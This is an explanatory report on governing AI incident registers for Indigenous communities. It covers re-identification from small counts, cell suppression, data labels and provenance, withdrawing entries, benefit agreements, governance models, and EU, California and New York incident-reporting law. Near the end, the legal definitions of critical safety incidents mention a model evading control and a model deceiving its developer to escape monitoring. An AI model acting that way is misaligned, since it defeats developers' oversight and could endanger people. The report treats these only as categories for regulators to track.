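Tables published separately can reveal private information when a reader combines them. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Standards for Working with Small Numbers* (2025) gives an example based on real birth records, with the places and year changed. One postcode had 82 births, 81 of them to mothers in one county and one to a mother just across the county line. If one agency published mothers' earlier pregnancies by postcode and another published them by county, a reader who knew the woman across the line could subtract one table from the other and learn how many times she had been pregnant. If two AI registers used different boundaries for a community, they could expose a family in the same way.

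*Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples* warns that meeting every legal duty on privacy may not stop people in small communities from recognising one another. Naming a large area can also identify someone. *A method for managing re-identification risk from small geographic areas in Canada* cites a federal court decision about reports of harmful drug reactions, which are similar to incident reports. The court noted that adding a person's province could make them identifiable.

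### What it costs to hide them

The usual remedy is to hide a second number. The State of Oregon tells its analysts to choose the next smallest value, which here is the 5 for policing. Readers then know only that the two hidden numbers add up to 8. If they also know Oregon's rule, they can work out that the child protection number is between 2 and 6. It can't be 1 or 7, because the other hidden number would then be 7 or 1, and the analyst would have hidden the 6 for benefits before a 7. But to protect three cases, the analyst has hidden which categories eight of the town's 14 harms belong to, and people who want to question the police can no longer see a number that was safe to publish by itself.

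Protecting a small group hides more data when a table has both rows and columns. The California Health and Human Services Agency's *Statistical Masking* calls for at least two hidden cells in each affected row and column. In a worked example from the Arkansas Department of Health, an analyst breaks down 450 people by age and race and hides the cell for one small group. The analyst then hides three more cells so that readers can't work out the group's size by subtraction. The four hidden cells contain 120 people, more than a quarter of the total, although the small group has at most nine.

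Arkansas generally hides every count from 1 to 9, following federal practice. A US statistics agency had previously hidden only counts from 1 to 4, and found that this failed to protect an individual's information. The stricter rule would hide every category for the town of 400. Schmit and colleagues object that such rules hide Native people more than others because their numbers are small in most places. A register can avoid much of this loss by giving the nation the full table and the public a version with small counts hidden.

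Merging areas allows a number to be published but may hide the problem. Suppose software wrongly flags 12 people in the town of 400, and eight in three neighbouring towns with a total of 3,600 people. The rate is 3 percent in the first town but 0.5 percent across all four. Readers can no longer see that one town has a serious problem, which may arise because its agency uses a different version of the software. If the towns belong to different nations, no nation can use the merged figure to learn about its own citizens. Combining several years of data avoids these difficulties but delays the warning.

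None of these methods protects a whole group from stigma. If software flagged 45 of the 50 households on one street, readers would know that any given household there had a 90 percent chance of having been flagged. The Arkansas standards call this "group identification". Hiding small counts doesn't prevent it, because 45 is a large count, and neither does removing names. An editor could report the software's error without identifying the street.

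### Labels, provenance and legal force

Some records should be available only on certain conditions, which readers need to know. Local Contexts, an organisation that develops tools for Indigenous communities, offers labels and notices for this purpose. A community writes and applies a label itself, for example to say that outsiders should not use a recording commercially or that only community members should hear it. A museum, researcher or register uses a notice to tell readers that Indigenous peoples may have rights or interests in the material. The notice can be a placeholder until the community decides what to say.

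In November 2025 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets standards, published a technical standard for recording such connections, the *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (IEEE 2890). It describes how to digitally embed data's provenance, meaning where the data came from and how people have used them, so that later users can identify Indigenous data and, where appropriate, share benefits. The University of Arizona's *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* credits Stephanie Russo Carroll, a researcher on Indigenous data sovereignty, with leading the work. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *IEEE Provenance*, the standard covers historical collections as well as new data, so a register could apply it to old entries. Local Contexts' *First global standard on Indigenous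 Peoples' data* says that anyone can download it free.

None of these tools is law, and a reader who ignores a label usually breaks no legal duty.

| Tool | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Local Contexts label | Tells readers what the community expects | Nobody, by itself |
| Local Contexts notice | Tells readers that Indigenous peoples may have an interest | Nobody, by itself |
| IEEE 2890 | Sets out how to record provenance | Nobody, unless a law, funder or contract requires it |
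| Copyright licence, such as Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence | Permits copying on stated conditions | People who copy protected material, within the limits of copyright |
| Access agreement | Sets conditions for a named reader | The people and organisations that sign it |

A licence gives a register limited protection, because copyright covers a writer's wording and not the facts. Someone could read about the River mother, rewrite the facts and publish them without a licence. An access agreement can cover the facts as well, but it does not bind a stranger who receives a leaked copy.

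Labels are still useful because many readers will respect a community's wishes once they know them. A register can also put the label's conditions in an access agreement, which makes them binding on anyone who signs. If a community has asked not to be named, the provenance field belongs in the restricted record, because naming the nation that the data came from may expose the community.

### Withdrawing an entry

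Suppose the River mother agrees to publication and two years later asks for her story to be taken down. The editor can remove it from the register in minutes, but other copies will be much harder to remove.

The editor deletes her account from the entry and checks related pages, translations and any web address that contains her name. A short notice should replace the account, giving the entry's number and the date of withdrawal, so that the count of incidents does not change. The evidence about the city's score can also stay, because it is not hers to withdraw. The city should not be able to use the same procedure to remove it.

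After a report is withdrawn, a search engine may show the old text until it visits the page again. The editor can set the page to return a "gone" status and ask the search company to remove its stored copy. Web archives need a separate request, and the newspaper that first published the story may refuse to change anything.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) offers dated, downloadable copies of its database so that researchers can cite the version they used. Deleting a live entry does not change those files. The editor can replace them with versions that leave the withdrawn text blank, and publish a note of the change. Researchers can still use the new files to reproduce a count of incidents, but not a study of the wording. Copies people have already downloaded will not change, and a register cannot revoke permission to use them if it released them under a Creative Commons licence.

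**Derived datasets.** MIT's tracker and the merged collection by Allmendinger and colleagues both contain AIID records. Their owners need a list of withdrawn entry numbers, and those who signed an agreement should be required to check it. It is better to send the list directly to known users, because posting it publicly would show curious readers which entries to look up in old copies. If a register allows anonymous downloads, its operators won't know who those users are and can't send them the list.

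Deleting a report does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The developer could retrain the model without the report, but few would do so for one entry. "Unlearning" methods are designed to remove particular information from a model, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. A filter can stop one product from repeating the report without removing it from the model. Regulators, unlike a register, can sometimes require a company to delete the model itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed using its users' photos.

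Models that anyone can download are even harder to withdraw. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, objects to speech models that Meta built for four Indigenous languages in Canada. It says Meta used scraped recordings and released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. Companies often publish such models under open licences, which let anyone reuse them and add to the original harm. If Meta deleted its own copy, any copies that others had downloaded would remain.

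The editor should explain these limits before asking the River mother for consent. The editor can promise that she may withdraw the report from the register's own page at any time, but cannot promise this for the public copies.

### The Algonquian dictionaries

The Algonquian Dictionaries Project shows how a community can demand deletion after someone takes its data. For more than 20 years, linguists and Indigenous language groups in Canada have built online dictionaries together. Students working on machine translation asked for the full files for one language and learned that they needed the language group's permission. They extracted the dictionary's entire set of trilingual examples anyway, although the public site did not offer it in that form. In October 2023, they presented a paper that claimed a collaboration with the Indigenous group at a conference where one of the dictionary's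 Indigenous editors was in the audience.

The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors sent a joint letter asking for the data to be deleted from all repositories, collections and backups, and for the word "collaboration" to be removed from the research programme. The requests, as reported, do not mention models already trained on the data.

*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) cites the demand as an example of CARE providing practical protection. That is too optimistic, because no published account shows whether the students complied with the demand for deletion. The letter did at least identify the data and state clearly what the group wanted, which would have been much harder if nobody had noticed the paper.

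A team of European linguists asked permission to use Algonquian data and drafted an agreement that respected OCAP, but the Indigenous group refused because of the earlier extraction. The linguists accepted this and left Algonquian languages out of their study. The dictionary project had first planned to ban data mining "without permission", but it lacked the staff to handle requests and banned it altogether. A register that offers restricted access will need to budget for staff to answer requests, or its restricted tier will in practice be closed.

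### A default tier for each kind of report

The defaults below are starting points, and the people with authority over each part of a report can agree to more openness.

| Kind of report | Default tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A system fault shown by a court, regulator, company document or sound test | Public | Other people need the warning, and the deployer should not be able to hide its conduct |
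| A news story about a private person | Public, without the name until the person agrees | The fault is already news, but a database makes the name easier to find and copy |
| An account that someone gives directly to the register | Restricted | The person can choose the readers and can allow publication later |
| A report in which AI involvement is only suspected | Restricted | Staff can look for similar cases without accusing an agency on weak evidence |
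| Counts for a nation or small town | Full table for the nation, masked totals for the public if the nation agrees | The nation can plan, and outsiders cannot easily identify families |
| Sacred knowledge, or recordings that a people has not released | Held by the community alone | A public warning rarely needs them, and nobody can undo their release |
| Testimony against a community authority | Restricted, with no access for that authority | Witnesses may live near the people they accuse |

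When staff are unsure whether to publish details about a person or a people, they should start with the more closed tier, because they can open a record later but cannot recall a public one. This doubt should not delay a warning about the system, since other people may already be using it. Each restricted record also needs a review date, perhaps a year away. Without one, an agency's failure could stay hidden long after the family stops wanting privacy.

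## Making sure the community benefits from the record

The River mother can give her account, approve the entry, choose who reads it, and still get nothing in return. The CARE principle of collective benefit exists to prevent this, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance asks people who work with Indigenous data for "openly available evidence" of the benefits. To provide it, a register needs a definition of benefit that someone can check. A workable one has four parts:

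- The community learns what the register found.
- It can use the data for its own purposes.
- Its members gain skills, or pay for the work they do on the register.
- Someone harmed gets a remedy, or the system that caused the harm changes.

The register's staff can provide findings, data and pay, but remedies and changes to a system depend on an agency, a company or a court. A remedy for one person may do little for her people. If the city apologises to the River mother and closes her file, it still scores other River families the same way. All of them would benefit if the city stopped adding points for crowded bedrooms.

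Each community can change this list. *Indigenous rights-based approaches to decolonising research methodologies in settler colonial contexts* argues that Indigenous measures of success should determine what counts as a benefit. One nation may care most about a lawsuit and another about training its own analysts.

Registers usually offer a more general benefit: engineers read about failures and build safer systems. The harmed community may be the last to get those systems. Suppose the supplier of the eye-screening tool reads about its false positives in Aboriginal patients and retrains it. Large city hospitals may buy the new version at once, while a remote clinic keeps the old one until its contract ends. Safer AI elsewhere should not count as collective benefit, because the patients whose false results led to the warning would have gained nothing yet.

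### What happened after incidents entered the AI Incident Database

*From Incidents to Insights*, by Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), is the most detailed study of responses to AIID incidents. They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and sorted the incidents by the kind of people harmed and by who had built and deployed the system. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents where editors had tagged at least one report as a response. AIID defines a response as a public, official reply from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system.

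Most of the 163 tagged reports did not fit that definition. (One passage gives the total as 64, but the paper's percentages fit 163.) Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest contained remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained, or reactions from victims, parents and legislators. Even the official statements, such as Microsoft's on its racist chatbot Tay, promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned.

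Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but only 33 percent of those with a response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4 percent of all incidents, but 29 percent of those with a response. Most of these last incidents involved deepfakes, and other people reacted because there was nobody to hold responsible. For example, after fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, the police investigated and legislators proposed new laws.

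Substantive responses from the organisations responsible usually followed legal pressure. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. Legislators held the company to account in three, and the other four mostly led to acknowledgements or temporary changes. Harmed organisations seemed to get better responses than harmed individuals. Microsoft answered the Tay incident with a blog post, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when it harmed an organisation. That comparison involves only two cases, and the researchers call the evidence tentative.

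The results for government systems are discouraging for the River families. The researchers found only one response in cases where a public institution had deployed another organisation's system and harmed the public. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

Richards and colleagues warn that these patterns describe the database, not AI harms in general, because AIID relies on mostly English-language news. An incident without a tag may have drawn a response, and a tagged response may not have helped the victim. Still, the study gives little reason to expect an entry to lead to a remedy unless someone with legal power acts on it.

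### What companies told their investors

Public companies in the United States must tell investors about important risks, so their filings are another way to check whether recorded harms had any effect. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's earlier filings with its first filing after the incident.

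| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither ("missed") | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies missed 41 percent of harms to individuals or organisations, 53 percent of harms to groups and 78 percent of harms to society. They missed 98 percent of "social system harms", such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers argue that companies disclose what may cost them money, and that a harm spread across society rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. The 53 percent figure covers many groups that are not peoples, so it is not specific to Indigenous communities.

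Disclosure has improved for some harms. Companies missed 85 percent of incidents involving discriminatory or toxic content before 2024, but only 3 percent since. However, a general warning about bias is not a response to a particular case, and only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (about 1 percent) led a company to revise an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

The 50 percent figure depends heavily on how the researchers matched incidents to filings. The missed share falls to 42 percent if incidents are matched using seven broad types of risk instead of 24, and to 26 percent if any mention of AI harm counts. Language models did most of the labelling, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection involved no company that files with the regulator. The study cannot show whether a missed incident cost the company nothing or the company did not disclose the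 cost. The River families' city would not be in the study, though the maker of its software might be.

Where companies did change their systems, the researchers attribute the changes to regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure. For example, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

### What a register can give back

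| Offer | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Report back to the community | Travel, interpreting and a meeting | A short summary that nobody can use |
| Access to raw records | Secure storage, and staff to answer requests | Unexplained files, or a leak that exposes neighbours |
| Referral to legal or support services | The partner's time | The service is full, and the family misses a deadline |
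| Pay for community reviewers | Wages and administration | One representative gets the money and hesitates to criticise the register |
| Conditions on commercial reuse | Legal drafting and monitoring | A company ignores the terms and nobody notices |

The best evidence on **reports back** and **raw records** comes from scientific research in Nunatsiavut, a self-governing Inuit region in Labrador, Canada. Ortenzi, Flowers and colleagues (2024), in *Good data relations key to Indigenous research sovereignty*, checked all 369 projects that a regional government committee approved between 2011 and 2021. Researchers had said they would share data from 203 of them. Only 66 projects returned anything, even after the team wrote to ask. Most returns were one-page summaries, and full spreadsheets often came without an explanation of their contents. Some researchers had lost or destroyed their data,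 and many were waiting until they had published.

Having a local partner made no difference to whether a project returned data. Researchers who said they had signed a written agreement with the government returned data more often, and often before publication. This may be because careful researchers are more willing to sign, but an agreement takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

Outside researchers often asked whether Nunatsiavut had the capacity to store the data. Ortenzi and colleagues answer that returning data is a question of rights, not capacity. They are right that the community is entitled to the data, but secure storage costs money, and the team could not find some data that researchers said they had already returned. Losing accounts of abuse would be much worse than losing fish counts, so the register should pay for storage if the community wants its own copy.

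Presenting findings at a meeting, rather than only in a summary, lets people question them. In Brazil, researchers who had studied diet and weight among the Xukuru people presented their results at a special meeting of the Indigenous district health council, according to *Bem Comer and indigenous pathways of healing* (2026). Projects can also share raw records. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) describes a database on missing and murdered Indigenous relatives that Indigenous-led groups can request access to by email, explaining what data they need and how they intend to use them.

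**Referral** is probably the most likely of the five to lead to a remedy, because so many substantive responses came through courts and regulators. Staff should book the appointment for the family rather than just give them a phone number, and later ask whether they saw anyone.

**Pay** recognises that checking labels and drafts is skilled work. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which three disability organisations were paid under contract to take part. Each organisation compiled 400 photographs for AI training and wrote its own licence for them. One project lead in each organisation made the final decisions, so the study does not show how far ordinary members benefited. If a register paid reviewers $50 an hour and each entry took two hours, reviewing 60 entries a year would cost $6,000 a year. Reviewers must be paid whether or not they approve the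 entries.

Those licences set **conditions on reuse**. The organisations started from a standard Creative Commons licence and added clauses on permitted uses, banned uses and respectful representation. They found this useful but still worried about monitoring and enforcement. One of the two starting licences, CC0, also creates a legal difficulty because it gives up the owner's rights, which contradicts any ban added to it.

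Some African language projects charge for reuse instead. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a licence that lets researchers and African companies use a set of isiXhosa speech recordings free, while other companies pay. The fees must fund more recordings in the language. The paper projects that the collection could grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year. But its assumed monthly fees start at 1 percent of the collection's original cost and rise by 20 percent each quarter. A year's fees would total about 16 percent of that cost, enough for less than two more hours of recordings at the original price.

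Fees suit a register of harms even less. A company could use the facts in a public entry without paying, and a nation may find it offensive to sell its members' restricted testimony. Requiring the nation's agreement before any company uses restricted records is simpler than setting prices.

### Writing a benefit agreement

A benefit agreement is a contract that sets out what the register will return to a community, when, and who will pay. Plant Success' *Benefit Sharing with Indigenous People* (2022), a fact sheet for biological research, lists what such an agreement should contain, including the parties, the purpose of collection, ownership and any transfer to third parties. A register's agreement should also give dates for reporting back to the community, set rates of pay and name the person responsible for referrals. Who can enforce the agreement depends on how the community and the register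 share control.

Payments should not depend on future profits. Brooks, Sterling and colleagues (2024) mention an agreement that promised the San 6 percent of the royalties that the CSIR, a South African research council, would earn from a drug. The San's knowledge of the hoodia plant had led to the research. Unilever abandoned its hoodia product in 2008, so there was little to share.

The agreement also has to fit the register's other contracts. Guidance for staff of Australia's National Indigenous Australians Agency, NIAA (2025), warns that a standard government clause may conflict with a community's right to control its cultural and intellectual property. The clause lets the government use material produced under a contract, as well as existing material, and license it to the public. A register that accepted a grant on these terms could promise a nation control it had already given away.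 The parties can amend the clause if both agree.

### Whether a register should promise anything

Some people will object that a register should promise only to inform, because it cannot order a refund or switch off a system. The objection is serious because people may mistake a report to the register for a formal complaint, as they may with Safespace.

But people who give testimony and hear nothing back may trust institutions even less. The evidence for this comes from hospital staff, so it applies only by analogy. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a South African nurse says there is "no point in me reporting something" without feedback. Maternity staff in *Beyond the report* described visible results as a strong reason to report and were frustrated by stock replies such as "we are recruiting". Unlike hospital staff, the River mother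 has no duty to report, and if she hears nothing back even once, she may tell her relatives not to give testimony.

A register can therefore promise what its staff control, such as a reply by a set date, a meeting with the community and a booked appointment with a lawyer. It can also promise to ask the agency for a remedy and pass on the answer, while making clear that the agency may refuse. If it lacks the resources even to reply, it should work only from public documents and not collect testimony.

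### A one-page yearly check

A precedent for checking such promises is the planned CARE Data Maturity Model. According to a SciDataCon conference abstract, it would assess organisations against "measurable actions" for governing Indigenous data. A check for one community can be much shorter. In this example, which uses invented figures, 48 River citizens reported harms during the year.

| Item | Promised | Result |
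|---|---|---|
| People who received a personal reply within 30 days | 48 | 41 |
| Open meetings on the findings, with an interpreter | 2 | 1 |
| River's requests for records answered within 30 days | All 6 | 5 |
| River's own uses of the data | No target | 2: a housing bid and a submission to the city |
| Paid hours for River reviewers | 120 | 120, at $50 an hour |
| River citizens trained to analyse the data | 2 | 1 |
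| Families wanting legal help who saw a lawyer before their deadline | All 20 | 12 |
| Commercial requests referred to River before any reuse | All 3 | 3; River refused 2 |
| Families who had a decision reversed or received compensation | No target | 3 |
| Changes to the risk score | No target | The city removed the points for crowding |
| The River board's judgement | In its own words | "Useful, but too slow" |

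The register kept its promises on pay and commercial requests but failed eight of the 20 families who needed a lawyer. An average score would hide this, so the check should not include one. River's board should be able to inspect the evidence for each row, such as dated replies and payment records. If the register misses the same target two years in a row, the agreement could also require it to stop taking new River reports until it fixes the problem.

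The rows on remedies need strict definitions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) separates restitution, compensation, changes to a system and policy reform from outcomes that are symbolic or still pending. By that standard, a mayor's statement of regret is symbolic if nothing else happens. The same is true when officials attend the launch of a report, as Hinaki says they do for Call It Out's reports in *Call It Out*. An apology can still matter a great deal to a family, and *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) treats acknowledgment as one of four goals of repair, alongside attribution, remedy and reform, so staff can record apologies in a separate row.

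Staff should also record the city's change to the score without claiming credit for it, since a lawsuit or an election may have caused it. River should get the full table, but the public version may need to hide small counts, such as the three families who obtained a remedy.

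## Choosing who governs the register

River's board can see from the yearly check that eight families never reached a lawyer, but only someone with power over the register can improve it. Some of that power is over the entries, and covers admitting, changing, restricting and deleting them and setting the categories. The rest is over the organisation, and covers holding the servers, appointing and removing directors, and cutting the funding. If a community controls only the entries, whoever controls the organisation can take that control away at a single board meeting.

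The Indigenous institutions described below run health surveys, review research or record missing and murdered people. None runs an AI incident register, so each is a precedent only by analogy.

| Form | Who controls entries and categories | Who holds the servers | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can cut the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside body with community advisers | Its editors, after hearing advice | The outside body | The outside body | Its donors |
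| Shared control with reserved Indigenous votes | Its editors, but Indigenous directors can block decisions on Indigenous data | Usually the outside body | The outside body and the nations, each for its own seats | Its donors |
| Community-held register | The community | The community, or a host it chooses | The community | The community or its donors |
| Federated register | Each community for its own records, and all of them jointly for the shared fields | Each community, with a small shared server | Each community, and all of them jointly for the shared office | Each member's funders, and those of the shared office |
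| State regulator | Officials, within limits set by law | The state | The government | The legislature |

### Advisers to an outside body

The three main AI registers are outside bodies, and adding community advisers would be their cheapest reform. Five advisers working 40 hours a year at $50 an hour would cost $10,000 a year. They could catch an offensive label or the wrong name for a people before publication, but the editors could overrule them and publish anyway.

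After the Urban Indian Health Institute listed more cases of missing and murdered Indigenous women in Seattle than in any other city it studied, Seattle approved $161,000 for a strategic adviser on such cases inside its police department. The Seattle Indian Health Board also worked with the department under contract. According to The Columbian's *Native group cuts ties with Seattle Police Department*, the board met "continuous pushback" on its recommendations, most notably on recording victims' tribal affiliation. The board had no power to make the department record this information, so it eventually stopped working with the department.

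Australia has a national version of the advisory form. In its 2024 *Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data*, the National Indigenous Australians Agency asks federal agencies to work in partnership with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people on data about them. The agencies keep legal control of the data, and communities cannot overrule them. The framework does not cover the state governments, which run most of the police forces, public hospitals and child-protection services that people report to Call It Out.

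Editors of an outside register can give their advisers some leverage by promising to publish any advice they reject, along with their reasons. The editors would then have to defend a bad decision in public, though they could still make it.

### Reserved votes on a shared board

The AI Incident Database has three voting directors. If it added two Indigenous directors, the original three could still outvote them. Reserved seats therefore need a second rule, under which any decision on Indigenous data requires a majority of the Indigenous directors as well as of the whole board. The two Indigenous directors could then stop the register from naming a nation, even if the other three wanted to name it, but they could not force the register to publish anything or spend money.

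The nations need to appoint and remove these directors themselves, and the bylaws should prevent the rest of the board from repealing that rule on its own. Even then, two directors cannot speak for hundreds of Indigenous peoples. They can vote on general policy, such as whether to allow AI training on entries, but for a particular entry they should follow the decision of the nation it describes.

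Tribal research review boards have a stronger veto because researchers need their approval. In 2019 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated a data-sharing agreement with the Navajo Nation for a long-term study of children's health. The agency wanted Navajo families in the study, and researchers needed the Nation's approval to work with them. A register that summarises newspapers needs nobody's approval, so its founders would have to grant the nations a veto voluntarily. It is also hard to measure how well review boards prevent misuse, because there is little evidence of the studies they stop.

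The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, has proposed a similar veto for archived studies of tribes. Nobody could use the data until a designated tribal authority approved. But if the authority missed an agreed deadline, the agency's own "Tribal scientist" would decide. This keeps research moving but returns power to the funder whenever a tribal office is too short of staff to respond in time. A tribe could also delegate the decision to the scientist from the start, which is less troubling because the tribe chooses it.

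The Indigenous Wellness Research Institute's *Research Data Request Process* requires the institute's approval and, for data that a tribe owns or governs, the tribe's approval. A register could adopt the same rule for its restricted records.

In New Zealand, Māori leaders want shared authority across the whole public service. In 2023, Te Kāhui Raraunga published the *Māori Data Governance Model*, which sets out how agencies should govern Māori data, from collection and storage to access and reuse. Its AI framework of October 2025 builds on that model. According to RNZ, the framework recommends an independent monitoring body, an open register of the algorithms that public agencies use, and the ability to leave a system that proves prejudiced. An algorithm register would help with attribution, since a family could look up whether an agency uses a risk score. The iwi leaders can only urge agencies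 to adopt the framework.

### A register that the community holds

The Sovereign Bodies Institute, a non-profit that described itself as entirely Indigenous, held a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people in the United States and Canada. Annita Lucchesi, its executive director, had begun the database in 2015. It contained 4,749 names by August 2021, according to A&E. The institute collected them from police records, missing-person databases, news coverage, archives and families. When a family wanted a relative counted but not named, the institute entered the person as "Name Withheld".

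Nobody could download the Sovereign Bodies Institute's database. Its *Request Data* required applicants to state who they were, which records they needed and how they would use them. Staff refused people who had not shown that they could care for the data in keeping with Indigenous values, and applicants could appeal to the board. From January 2023 the institute processed requests only twice a year, so someone who applied in early February waited until July. That wait is too long for a warning about software that clinics are using now, though it may be acceptable for a history project.

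The institute's rules were tested when the FBI and the Canadian government both asked for its database, according to Lucchesi's interview for the Montana Native News Project's *The Sovereign Bodies Institute*. The institute spent several months travelling to ask Indigenous communities what they thought. Most people opposed sharing the database, and no relative of a victim was comfortable with the idea, so the institute refused. This is good evidence that a community-held register can protect records from governments that ask for them. However, the institute could not force police to provide records, and Lucchesi complained that they ignored requests or supplied inaccurate data.

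The Sovereign Bodies Institute closed in autumn 2024, and the closure notice in its *About SBI* names no new keeper for the database. The institute had refused grants from colonial governments and extractive industries, which protected its independence but left it with fewer sources of money. There is no evidence that this caused the closure.

A change of leadership can also endanger records that families entrusted to an organisation. Truthdig's *A DNA Archive Critical to Identifying Missing Migrants Itself Goes Missing* describes Colibrí, a US organisation that collected DNA to help identify migrants who had died. Families gave it their information to find missing relatives. A new director took over in 2022, when Colibrí was close to failing, and a colleague soon objected that a graduate student had used the database to find interviewees for her research.

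A community-held register should settle what happens to its records before it accepts the first one. Its founding document can name a successor, require fresh consent before the successor uses any testimony, and order the deletion of accounts whose owners refuse or cannot be found. The register should also set aside enough money to do this work.

Other communities arrange access differently. Starla Thompson, a citizen of the Forest County Potawatomi Nation, built a database for Waking Women Healing Institute that the group uses to decide where to offer services. *Justice Delayed* (Kruse, 2025) reports that the group occasionally shares data with police to help an investigation. The Navajo Nation's task force on missing relatives is developing a "sovereign database" with Navajo Technical University, according to *MMDR Task Force Advances Sovereign Database to Address Missing Diné Relatives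 Crisis* (Native News Online, 2025).

A register can have gaps even when the community it describes governs it. Women of the Métis Nation's *MMIWG2S+ Database Project FAQs* explains that the project draws on publicly available sources, including records any researcher can request from government agencies. A Métis register of AI harms that relied on the same kinds of sources would let Métis people control how they were described, but it would still miss harms that no agency or journalist had recorded.

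### What governments require companies to report

Only a state can order a company to disclose a failure, and few companies disclose failures voluntarily. According to CalMatters (2025), only three of 13 AI companies in a Stanford study regularly reported incidents. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require such reporting.

**European Union.** Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Under the definition in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

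- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The clause on fundamental rights could cover unlawful discrimination against a Sámi family in Sweden or Finland, even if nobody was physically hurt.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is therefore in force before the rules that determine who must obey it, and it is unsettled whether any provider has to report in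 the meantime.

Enforcement is also behind schedule. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their AI authorities, according to the trade outlet Forkast. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73, but the final guidance had not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the state of the law after May 2026.

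A city's existing software may stay outside the rules for even longer. Systems in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions on public benefits but does not mention child-protection scores, so a European family in the River mother's position might have to argue that the Act covers the score.

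Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025. The European Commission published a template for these reports that November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

People harmed by an AI system cannot file a report under either article, but Article 85 lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The AI Office may act on such complaints about the systems it supervises. The Act creates no public register of serious incidents. However, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents held under the Act when they need them for their work, so a Sámi organisation could take its concern to an equality ombudsman.

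The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

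Both laws cover "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.
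- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
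| Harms covered | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights duties | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Usual deadline | 15 days at most | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | No public register | No public register | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Can affected people report? | They can complain about a breach | They can complain about a breach | Yes | Yes |
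| In force in December 2026? | Formally, but its present effect is unsettled | Yes | Yes | No; starts 1 January 2027 |

Neither American law would cover the risk score in the River example, because it needs far fewer than 10²⁶ operations and a wrongful investigation causes no bodily injury. Even a chatbot that contributed to one person's death would usually not qualify, unless someone had tampered with the model or its developer had lost control of it.

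Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which members of the public can submit reports in confidence. California's emergency services office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) uses the same wording. Both states require the form to cover the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Neither requires a field for the harmed party, so the yearly summaries will probably not show whether any victims were Indigenous.

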